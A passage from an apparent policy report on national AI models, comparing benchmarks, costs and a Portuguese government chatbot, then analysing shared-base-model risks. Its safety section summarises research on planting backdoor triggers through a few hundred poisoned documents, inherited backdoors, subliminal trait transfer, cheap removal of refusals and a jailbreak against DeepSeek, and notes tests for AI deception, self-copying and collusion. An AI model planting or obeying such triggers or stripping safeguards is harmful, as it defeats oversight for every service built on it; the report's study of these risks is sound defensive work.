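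Privately owned models do not always score well either. On version 5, Mistral Large 4, from France's leading AI company, scored 26. K2 Horizon, from an institute at a state-founded university in Abu Dhabi, scored 18, the same as a model from the American start-up Reflection. Amazon's Ergo scored 38, second only to Moonshot's model among those with open weights. The best closed models are further ahead. In September, on a version between the two described here, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 53 points, while the third-best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash, had 42 (Artificial Analysis).

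India's main national model did worse than the Korean ones. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Sarvam's larger model 18 points in April 2026, on an earlier version of the index, while other open-weight models of about the same size scored between 22 and 33. The model did relatively well on office tasks but completed only 1.5 percent of the harder terminal jobs. It also scored −60 for factual knowledge, largely because it guessed when it should have declined to answer. Its predecessor, a smaller model built on one of Mistral's, scored 8, so training from scratch brought a large improvement, although Mistral's own newer small model had scored 27 by then.

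Artificial Analysis has no score for Apertus because it tests models through hosted services, and its page *Apertus 8B Instruct Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists no public service it could use. The nearest substitute comes from the developers of EuroLLM, a European model, who ran several public models on the MMLU exam questions. tsamardzic's side-by-side table of technical reports gives their results as 67.9 percent for the original Apertus with 70 billion weights, 69.8 for EuroLLM with 22 billion, and 80.1 for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion. EuroLLM's developers are not neutral, but they treated all three models alike. Reports from each model's own developers show a much wider gap, with 65.2 for Apertus and 86.4 for the previous Olmo.

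Olmo is as open as Apertus and less than half its size, so publishing the training data doesn't necessarily lead to low scores. Olmo's developers concentrated on English, the language of the exam, whereas Apertus was trained on more than a thousand languages. Apertus 1.5 improves on the earlier version but still scores lower than a much smaller Qwen model on most tests.

### Tests in local languages

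*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* notes that the Intelligence Index uses only English. The index therefore can't measure whether a national model is better at Korean law or Hindi conversation.

The evidence for an advantage in local languages is uneven. Apertus 1.5 translates Romansh far better than its European rivals, but the reasoning test in eleven languages provides only slight evidence of an advantage. GPT-NL did worse than Apertus even in Dutch. Build Fast with AI cites a 90 percent win rate for Sarvam's larger model in Indian languages, but that figure comes from Sarvam itself and needs an independent check.

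Public models seem to have the clearest advantage in languages so small that private labs have ignored them. For a language with tens of millions of speakers, the leading labs have plenty of text and a commercial reason to use it. An independent test of the Korean and Indian models against the best private ones, in Korean and Hindi, would settle much of the argument.

### A locally run chatbot in Portugal

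Since January 2025, Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has had a chatbot supplied by a large technology company. It helps people navigate more than 2,300 public services. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an alternative that researchers at the University of Lisbon built and ran on their own machines, in partnership with the agency responsible for the portal.

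The researchers copied about 2,300 pages from the portal and indexed them by paragraph. When someone asks a question, the program finds the page and section titles closest to it, and the language model decides whether the question concerns public services. If it does, the program retrieves up to three relevant pages and the model writes an answer from them. Otherwise it asks the user to rephrase. The model is Gervásio 70B, which the researchers made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 further on Portuguese text. They stored its weights in 4 bits each so it fits in about 48 gigabytes of memory.

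The test had 292 questions: 146 short ones and longer, chattier versions of the same 146. A few had no answer on the portal, such as how to claim back the cost of a Tarot reading. Another language model compared each reply with the correct passage and gave it between 0 and 5 points:

| System | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with the portal's pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
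| Official gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with the portal's pages | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system was as good as the commercial one for practical purposes. It refused to answer 98 percent of a separate set of 61 inappropriate questions, compared with 100 percent for the official chatbot. The local system's main fault was that it also refused 6 percent of the questions it should have answered.

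In the table, further training in Portuguese added 0.24 points to Llama's score on short questions, and access to the right pages added another 0.61. The 8-billion-weight model performed poorly even with those pages, so a public service still needs a reasonably strong base model.

The experiment has weaknesses. The judge was Llama 3.3, the model the researchers had built Gervásio from, and it may be biased towards answers that resemble its own. The researchers wrote the questions from the same pages their system searches, and no members of the public took part. Branco and colleagues also call the system affordable without giving its cost.

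The reported setup used ten Nvidia L40 chips and split the load between two copies of the model. With 100 people using it at once, 95 percent received the first 100 tokens, or about 75 words, within 30 seconds. With 500 users, the wait rose to 89 seconds. That is tolerable for a small agency but too slow for a national portal on a busy day, which would need more chips.

### Downloads, hosts and customers

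Most people who adapt an existing model start with one made by a company. By mid-2025 they had published more than 113,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek's models (Hugging Face, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Capability alone can't explain these differences, because DeepSeek's R1 was among the strongest free models of that year. Alibaba offered models in many sizes for many tasks and updated them often, so a developer with one GPU could find a suitable one. A national programme that releases one or two sizes a year would struggle to match that, even with an excellent model.

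Raw download counts are less informative. LG's Exaone 4.0 passed 500,000 downloads in two weeks in July 2025, before the Korean ministry had chosen its teams (Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models*). But automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model.

The number of companies that offer to run a model is a better sign of demand, since each one expects customers. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists 29 providers for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석* found no public service for SK Telecom's A.X K2.

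Infomaniak, a Swiss cloud company, hosts Apertus 1.5 commercially. modelcompare.dev's *Apertus v1.5 70B* lists its price as $0.87 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. DeepSeek charged $0.14 and $0.28 for V4 Flash in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026). Apertus therefore costs about six times as much for input and eleven times as much for output, so customers who choose it must want something other than performance.

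The known users of Apertus have other reasons for choosing it. The canton of Ticino wanted to keep its confidential documents in-house. One of Bajour's editors says they chose it because they know what they are building on. Bajour's search tool helps journalists find contradictions between what politicians said in the cantonal parliament and what they did later. CSCS reports that this work used to take days by hand, and that other newsrooms can now get the same tools through a shared publishing system.

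Current AI, an international partnership that is raising $2.5 billion for a public alternative to commercial AI, chose Apertus for similar reasons. It compared open-weight models on the origin of their data, openness, governance and command of languages. EPFL does not mention general ability as a criterion. Current AI then built an experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, on Apertus in seven weeks. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, Alpha Chat does not pose as a person, shows users how much time and energy they have used, and lets them delete all their data with one click. It is good evidence that outsiders can build on Apertus quickly, but it is too early to know whether people will keep using the chatbot.

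Elsewhere, the figures mostly describe ambitions. SK Telecom (2025) presented its first contest model as the basis for services that already had 20 million users, all of them potential users of the model. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* states that both models are in production. Neither statement shows how many people use a national model because they prefer it.

### Whether a trailing model is worth its cost

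Critics argue that users will choose the most capable model available, so a country that pays for a weaker one wastes its money. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) makes a milder case, that most countries do better to invest where they are strong and manage their dependence on others for the rest. It doesn't compare the costs of the two approaches.

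The first step is largely right for general use. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) observe in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that businesses and governments everywhere rely more on America's frontier models each day, and the hosting figures show that people who want free weights mostly take Chinese ones. But Apertus users are exceptions, and there may be many more like them among courts, hospitals and archives. The public figures don't show how many people use Apertus regularly, or how many would switch if a private lab offered the same privacy.

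A weaker model can still be useful for government work. Portugal's experiment used a version of a model that Meta released in 2024, and it matched a commercial chatbot because the job was to find the right page and summarise it. Much government work is like this. Critics would have to show that a task needs frontier ability before calling a weaker model useless for it.

Defenders of these programmes, including Apertus's leaders, reply that they aim to provide local control, inspection and skills rather than to compete at the frontier. Ticino and Lisbon have both achieved local control, but Lisbon used Meta's weights, and Ticino could have installed a Qwen model in the same data centre. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government which holds a model's weights controls the capability on its own terms. This argument applies to weights from any country, so it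 is a much stronger reason to pay for public servers and the people to run them than to pay for a training run.

Being able to inspect the training data is a better reason, since Alibaba and Moonshot don't publish theirs. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that studies AI accountability, grades the summaries of training data that developers publish under European rules. It gave the original Apertus an A for transparency, with 93 percent, the highest mark of any summary it had assessed. Apertus 1.5 received only a C, with 54 percent, partly because its summary mentions crawlers without explaining how the developers used them (AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*). These grades cover only a short document, and the full records are still far more open than a private lab's. But openness takes work with every release, and a busy team can neglect it. It is also unclear how often anyone uses the published records.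 Counting the faults that outsiders have found in the Apertus data and the developers have then fixed would measure the benefit of openness better than a grade does.

Skills are the hardest benefit to measure. Upstage's score rose from 14 in April 2026 to 42 in August on the same version of the index, which suggests its team is learning fast. Part of the improvement came from the model declining to answer more often. It attempted 41 percent of the questions in the factual test, down from 92, and its share of correct answers stayed at 19 percent. Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that five of the eight Korean models due to appear on Stanford's list of notable models came from the contest. But LG and Upstage were building models before the state helped them, and would probably have continued without that help. To credit the programme, the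 ministry would need to know what the participating engineers could do before and after it, and how many stayed in the country.

Whether a public model is worth funding also depends on its cost. CSCS gave Apertus and related research more than 10 million GPU-hours, worth about $25 million at $2.50 an hour. Trained engineers, a usable Romansh translator and a few dozen institutions that need to know what is in their model could plausibly justify that expense. Korea's frontier programme will cost about 140 times as much, so benefits of that kind would not be enough, and it needs a model that large numbers of Koreans choose to use.

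Before paying for a national or private model, a ministry could have a group of its own civil servants try both, along with a free Chinese model, on the same documents and with the models' names hidden. It could then record how long each task took and how many errors got through. The Lisbon team did something similar with ten GPUs.

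## Safety when many systems share one base model

A ministry that has its own staff try out a model will learn how often it gets their work wrong, but not whether the hospitals, tax offices and banks that use the same model would go wrong at the same time. Yuan and colleagues raised this problem in BAAI's Roadmap, even though they argued there for shared base models. They point out that every model built on a base inherits the base's defects, and in their chapter on governance they call the pretrained model "a single point of failure for all downstream applications".

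### A hundred services with one base

Suppose that 100 public services use language models, and that each has a 1 percent chance of misreading a given letter. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1, whether or not the services share a base model. Sharing changes the variance, which measures how far the number of failures tends to stray from that average. For n services with failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between any two of them,

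variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

If the services fail independently, ρ is 0. If they always fail together, ρ is 1.

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 99 |
| Chance that no service fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |

Even a weak connection matters, since a correlation of 0.1 raises the variance to 10.8.

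When services share a base model, their failures tend to fall on the same letters, so the shared base is better for most letters because nothing fails at all. It is worse when the harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, a claimant wrongly rejected by one office can ask another, but this doesn't help if both make the same mistake. If two services each get one letter in 100 wrong, both get the same letter wrong once in 10,000 times when their failures are independent, but once in 100 when they share every failure. Their agreement also makes the mistake look like a sound decision.

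### How alike the errors of real models are

Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published the founding result in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it but still leave society worse off than separate, less precise judgments would.

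Real models fall somewhere between the two columns of the table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

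On that second set, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. The closest case to a national base model and the models built from it is a pair of Meta models, one of which can also process images. They chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time.

Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. A country that moves its services from three foreign models to one national model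 loses some variety, but probably much less than the difference between the table's columns suggests.

Some of the apparent monoculture may reflect hard questions, which different systems can get wrong independently. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two sets of answers, accounting for each question's estimated difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

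The researchers do not conclude that the models are independent. Their method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the correlations shrank to noise. The correlations returned as they added other companies' models. It remains unclear how much of the models' agreement comes from common origins. The cause makes no difference to someone whose valid claim every office rejects, but it matters to a government deciding whether to pay for a second base model, because a second model would not help with questions that all models find hard.

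Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 used one model in the same way, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interview.

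The results looked better in a fuller simulation, where each employer had one job and each applicant could accept only one. With a single shared model, successful applicants got jobs they liked more, because they had several offers to choose from. Employers did best with the latest models from different companies, whose accuracy made up for their similarity. This is a reason to let agencies choose a better model over the national one, even if they all choose the same one.

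### Poisoned training data

An attacker can try to poison a model by publishing text in the hope that a developer will train on it. The usual aim is a backdoor, such as a phrase that makes the model ignore its safety training. Yuan and colleagues report that companies worry about poisoning more than about other attacks on machine learning, and that the datasets behind big models are too large for people to check by hand.

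Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models safer. For example, an attacker would have to plant 15 billion tokens to supply 0.1 percent of Apertus's original 15 trillion.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and the others on half or twice as many. The researchers planted documents in the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

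When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. They also gave an existing model a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. When they continued training the model on clean text, the backdoor faded, but slowly and unevenly.

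The main experiment stopped at 260 billion tokens, and Apertus trained on nearly 60 times as many, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would affect a model trained on that much data. An attacker's documents would also have to get past the developers' filters. But a government cannot assume that a huge dataset will make poisoned documents harmless. If the attack works, it affects every school and clinic whose software uses the model, and a standard test will miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

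Publishing the training data helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can see which websites a programme uses and which pages its filters accept. But once somebody notices a suspicious trigger, anyone can search the data for it and find the pages that introduced it.

### Weaknesses that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a base model does not necessarily remove a backdoor planted in it. Yuan and colleagues describe BadEncoder, an attack in which researchers put a backdoor into an image model. The attack worked on CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and image classifiers built on the altered model inherited the backdoor.

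Ordinary flaws also carry over from a base model to the systems built on it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. To measure anchoring, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure such as 74 percent. A model without the bias should give the same answer both times.

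Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, the Allen Institute's OLMo and Google's T5, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different instructions. They fine-tuned each base three times on its own instructions and three times on the other's. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instructions. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same tendency. Four bases is a small sample, and fine-tuning changed how strong the biases were. Still, if a bank and a ministry adapt the same base to their own documents, they should not treat the two models' answers as independent.

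A shared base model also makes some attacks easier to prepare. Yuan and colleagues explain that an attacker who cannot inspect a system can look for inputs that fool a similar model and then try them on the target. If the base model's weights are open, the attacker already has a model similar to every service built on it and can test attacks in private.

### Subliminal learning

A trait can spread from one model to another through text that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and used them to fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model. The student became much more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

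According to a theory from the original research, this happens because the two models share weights. Training the student to copy any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, which also affects the student's answers on other subjects.

Most experiments find that subliminal learning is far weaker between models with different bases. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo.

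Skills can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher model trained to count letters wrote answers to 11,000 general instructions, and a student with the same base became better at counting letters after it was trained on those answers. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5 percent, about what it scored without the teacher.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which part of being "the same model" matters, using very small models whose developers had trained several versions with different starting weights, data order or both. When teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference for the animal was stronger than every comparison model's in 97 percent of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, the student's preference was strongest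 in only 19 percent of runs, and the typical gain was below one point. A shared base therefore makes the effect much stronger, though it is not strictly necessary.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it appeared only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student's rate of naming the wolf rose from 9 to 50 percent under the instructions used in training, but reached only 13 percent without them. Tang and colleagues found the effect after changing all the weights of a small model, so it is not confined to LoRA. But there is no good evidence that it would carry something as complicated as a political programme from one public service to another.

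The practical risk comes from synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Apertus 1.5 learned partly from reasoning by Kimi, Qwen and Gemma, whose different bases make this kind of transfer less likely. The risk would be greater if a hospital's version of Apertus wrote training data for a clinic's version, and removing every suspicious word from that data would not eliminate it. Using a teacher model with a different base is a simple precaution.

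### State media and state rules

Governments publish so much text that they can influence a model without secretly planting anything. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected for an official app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

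Only 12 percent of the matching documents were on known government or news sites. The rest were copies on other sites, so a developer who blocked official websites would fail to exclude most of them.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further pretrained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered no and referred to a "people's democracy". Other state news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text beforehand, so its answers were probably easier to shift than those of a model like Qwen would be.

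Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report that nine people compared answers to the same political questions, without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75 percent of cases. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the tests for memorised state media phrases and found that newer models complete the phrases more often than older ones did.

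Public models that try to serve small languages risk repeating state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8 percent of web text in Uyghur. The original Apertus was trained on a random sample of pages in its smaller languages, without quality filtering, which would leave a share like that unchanged. A Swiss model could repeat the Chinese government's views to Uyghur speakers without anyone in Switzerland intending it.

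The Latvian company Tilde screens Russian web pages on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights more strictly than other text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that Russian law suppresses disagreement on these subjects, so the pages mostly repeat the state's position. The stricter screening seems reasonable, but someone has to decide what counts as propaganda, and in a state programme that person may work for a government with its own position.

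State rules can affect a model's answers more visibly than state media does. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 3 percent. Some of the Chinese answers were also false. For example, one model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

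Chinese training data can't explain the whole difference, because the Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones in English. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Pan and Xu do not conclude that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM, from a model family that BAAI helped start, came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023. Its low refusal rate fits the idea that the rules increase refusals, but its university origins could also explain it.

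Both methods would work on national models elsewhere. Researchers could ask the Korean finalists' models about Korea's government in Korean and in English, or compare Apertus's German answers about Swiss policy with those of foreign models. Programmes that train on parliamentary debates, court rulings and ministry archives have particular reason to run these tests, because these are also state texts.

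### One repair, many copies

A shared base model has an important safety advantage because people need to inspect it only once. If 100 towns each used a different model, somebody would have to check all 100 for backdoors and biases, and few towns employ anyone who could. With a national base model, one well-paid team can check for these problems, and one corrected version can fix them for everybody.

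Full openness lets many more people inspect a model. Several of the experiments described above would have been impossible with a typical private model. Souly and colleagues could restart Pythia's training halfway through because its developers had published the code and intermediate versions. Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo partly because its instruction data was public. Anyone can repeat the search for state media on Apertus's training data, but only Alibaba can run it on Qwen's.

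The advantage is smaller for weights that people have already downloaded, because the developers cannot recall those copies or keep their safeguards in place. In 2023 researchers used a single GPU and less than $200 to remove nearly all the refusals from Llama 2's 70-billion-weight chat model. Retraining for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards, as the fall in Thomson's robustness score suggests.

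Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a better safeguard than teaching a model to refuse. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered texts related to biological weapons out of a dataset and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering does not protect against a user who already has the right documents.

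The ability to remove a subject from the data before training begins is a better argument for training from scratch than most of those that governments give. The Swiss team can do this, while a country that adapts Qwen has to accept whatever Alibaba left in. Filtering is harder to combine with publishing everything, because a public list of the removed documents would direct people to the material the filtering was meant to keep from them. A programme could publish the rest of its data and show that list only to trusted inspectors.

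Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so developers could also offer a new model as a hosted service for a few months first and fix the faults that users find. This would frustrate hospitals that want to run the new model themselves, but they could keep using the previous version in the meantime.

### Who tests national models

The Apertus developers do most of their own testing. *Apertus 1.5* describes a three-stage process. During fine-tuning, the developers teach the model to behave safely with ordinary users and check that it does not refuse too much. They use three tests to guide this work: BBQ for stereotypes, ToxiGen for hateful text about minorities, and WMDP for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. They hold back all other safety tests until later to avoid training the model just to pass them.

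In the second stage they run standard safety and security tests on release candidates. People then test each candidate by hand and can block its release, and independent outsiders get early access. The criteria for the manual test stay private because they could help someone misuse the model. That is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can repeat only the standard tests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also published safety results for the first version, with an appendix on faults they found in existing safety tests.

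In *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?*, the company LatticeFlow AI found the first version of Apertus "99% secure with guardrails in place". Guardrails are filters around the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The result is useful to a bank that plans to install the same filters, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe without them. LatticeFlow sells AI testing to companies and began as a spin-off from ETH Zurich, one of the universities that made the model.

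South Korea's contest scored safety only as part of a larger mark. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the government's National Information Society Agency (NIA) tested mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety in the first round. SK Telecom and LG AI Research shared the top score of 9.2 out of 10, which does not show how either did on safety. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026), the agency's second-round tests also covered safety and reliability in the context of Korean language and culture. The ministry's August score table combines the agency's second-round results with those from the international benchmarks.

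South Korea has done at least one separate safety test. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* reports that the government used its own tools to examine Kanana Essence 1.5, a local model that handles more than text. Its developer, Kakao, leads one of the consortia behind the free public chatbot. Kanana was a sensible model to test, but it is not one of the three finalists' models that the state is paying to develop.

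The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD. South Korea had already opened one in 2024 inside ETRI, the state laboratory that later joined NC AI's team in the contest. The science ministry pays for the contest, chooses the winners, intends to own shares in the frontier developer and wants public bodies to use the results. A bad safety result would embarrass the ministry, though none of this shows that anyone has softened a test.

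Private labs, like state developers, have a reason to be lenient when they test their own models. A government can check private labs' work, as Britain's AI Security Institute does when it tests American companies' models. When the state is the developer, a body independent of the programme has to do this, such as a national audit office, a university or another country's safety institute.

A government that tests another country's models may not be impartial. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It found that the most secure of them answered 94 percent of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in selling American AI, but DeepSeek's weights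 are public, so anyone who doubts the results can run the tests again. Switzerland and South Korea could go further by testing each other's models before release and publishing the results.

### Safety research at BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab

BAAI took an early interest in safety, issuing a set of AI principles with Beijing's universities in 2019. The 2022 Roadmap has a chapter on attacks and defences, in which Yuan and colleagues complain that developers judge most big models by their test scores and do not check their security thoroughly. They recommend using simulations to find the most likely failures and estimate their probability before a model is used where people could get hurt.

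In March 2024 BAAI hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, who signed a statement setting out several red lines for AI. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and BAAI's former chairman Zhang Hongjiang. The statement was not binding, so it was valuable mainly as evidence that leading Chinese and Western scientists feared the same things.

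Shanghai AI Laboratory has turned similar red lines into tests. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and a report that tested recent models against it. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-copying and collusion between models. Each area has a yellow line that calls for stronger safeguards and a red line at which developers should stop. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, but none crossed it for hacking. The hacking result in particular is too old to be reassuring about current models.

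The lab also trains safer models. To make SafeWork-R1, released the same month, it further trained a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, using automated checkers that rewarded safe, correct and well-reasoned answers. By the lab's own measurements, safety test scores rose by an average of 47 percent without a loss of general ability. The lab also applied the method to one of its own Intern models. Anyone can still download the original Qwen, so this work protects only people who choose the safer version.

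Both institutes joined the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025, a network that represents the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Its members are included because they know the subject well. As in South Korea, this means that organisations that build models for the state also help to speak for the safety of those models.

### How much depends on capability

Some of these dangers are smaller when a national model is less capable than the leading models. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download Kimi K3, which is far more capable than any of the Korean finalists' models, so releasing another weak model gives that person almost nothing. The risk is greater in languages that other developers neglect. A model that writes good Romansh helps translators, but it also helps fraudsters whose clumsy sentences used to give them away.

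Even a weak model can cause harm through everyday errors, inherited bias and state influence. It will misread more letters than a strong one, and the damage depends on how many offices use it and what they let it decide. By that standard, Apertus is a modest risk today because it has few users, while Qwen is a much larger shared point of failure than any national model because far more developers have adapted it. A country that adopts its own base model reduces its exposure to Qwen's faults but concentrates its services on another model.

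If South Korea's frontier programme succeeded in matching the best Chinese open models, a mistake in releasing the weights could have consequences outside Korea. Before it invests, the ministry should write safety tests into the contract and give an outside body the power to stop a release, because it will have much less bargaining power once it has bought the shares and the chips.

Better models will not eliminate shared failures. If a new base reduced each service's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected number of failures per letter among the 100 services would fall from 1 to 0.1. If the services still failed together, all 100 would fail on one letter in a thousand, and by then their staff would probably have stopped reading the letters.

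## Dependence, rivalry and concentration of power

An office whose staff no longer read letters depends on the model that reads them, and on whoever can change or withdraw it. Many governments that pay for their own base model want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Critics worry that such programmes will intensify an international race, or give the state the same power over its citizens that a foreign company would have had. Seven European countries now plan to share a laboratory, which would spread the cost but raises the question of who would control the results.

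### From a blocked interface to withheld models

In 2021, a BAAI expert warned of a "technological blockade" over a single product, the GPT-3 interface, which OpenAI did not offer in China. Ding and Xiao report that the expert, speaking in an official video, also compared the development of large models to "an arms race in AI" and wanted BAAI to release models under China's "discourse leadership".

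For some years the warning looked exaggerated, because Chinese developers could download Meta's LLaMA and soon had strong models of their own. By 2026 America's allies had similar worries. In April Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in June Dutch customers abruptly lost access to Fable. In November Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful models than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. In December Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a Paris conference that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

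A country can prepare for losing a service it already uses by keeping a replacement ready. That replacement won't make up for lacking a secret model that nobody sells, unless it is just as good. Grogan expects this kind of gap to become permanent, with a classified branch of American AI that has its own data and rules. Neither Apertus nor a Korean model that matched the best Chinese open models would protect a country against that.

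If the chance of a serious cut-off is 5 percent a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. South Korea's $3.5 billion frontier programme would then pay for itself as insurance for services already in use if a cut-off did about $15 billion more damage without the new model than with it. This calculation is rough because the 5 percent is an assumption, and it leaves out any other benefits the programme may have. It also has to compare the new model with the best alternative available in an emergency, which today is usually a Chinese model that anyone can download.

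### How much insurance remains when the chips are foreign

The Swiss and Korean programmes both depend on Nvidia. Singh and Sengupta point out that American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. South Korea has some bargaining power because Nvidia needs its memory chips, while Switzerland has much less.

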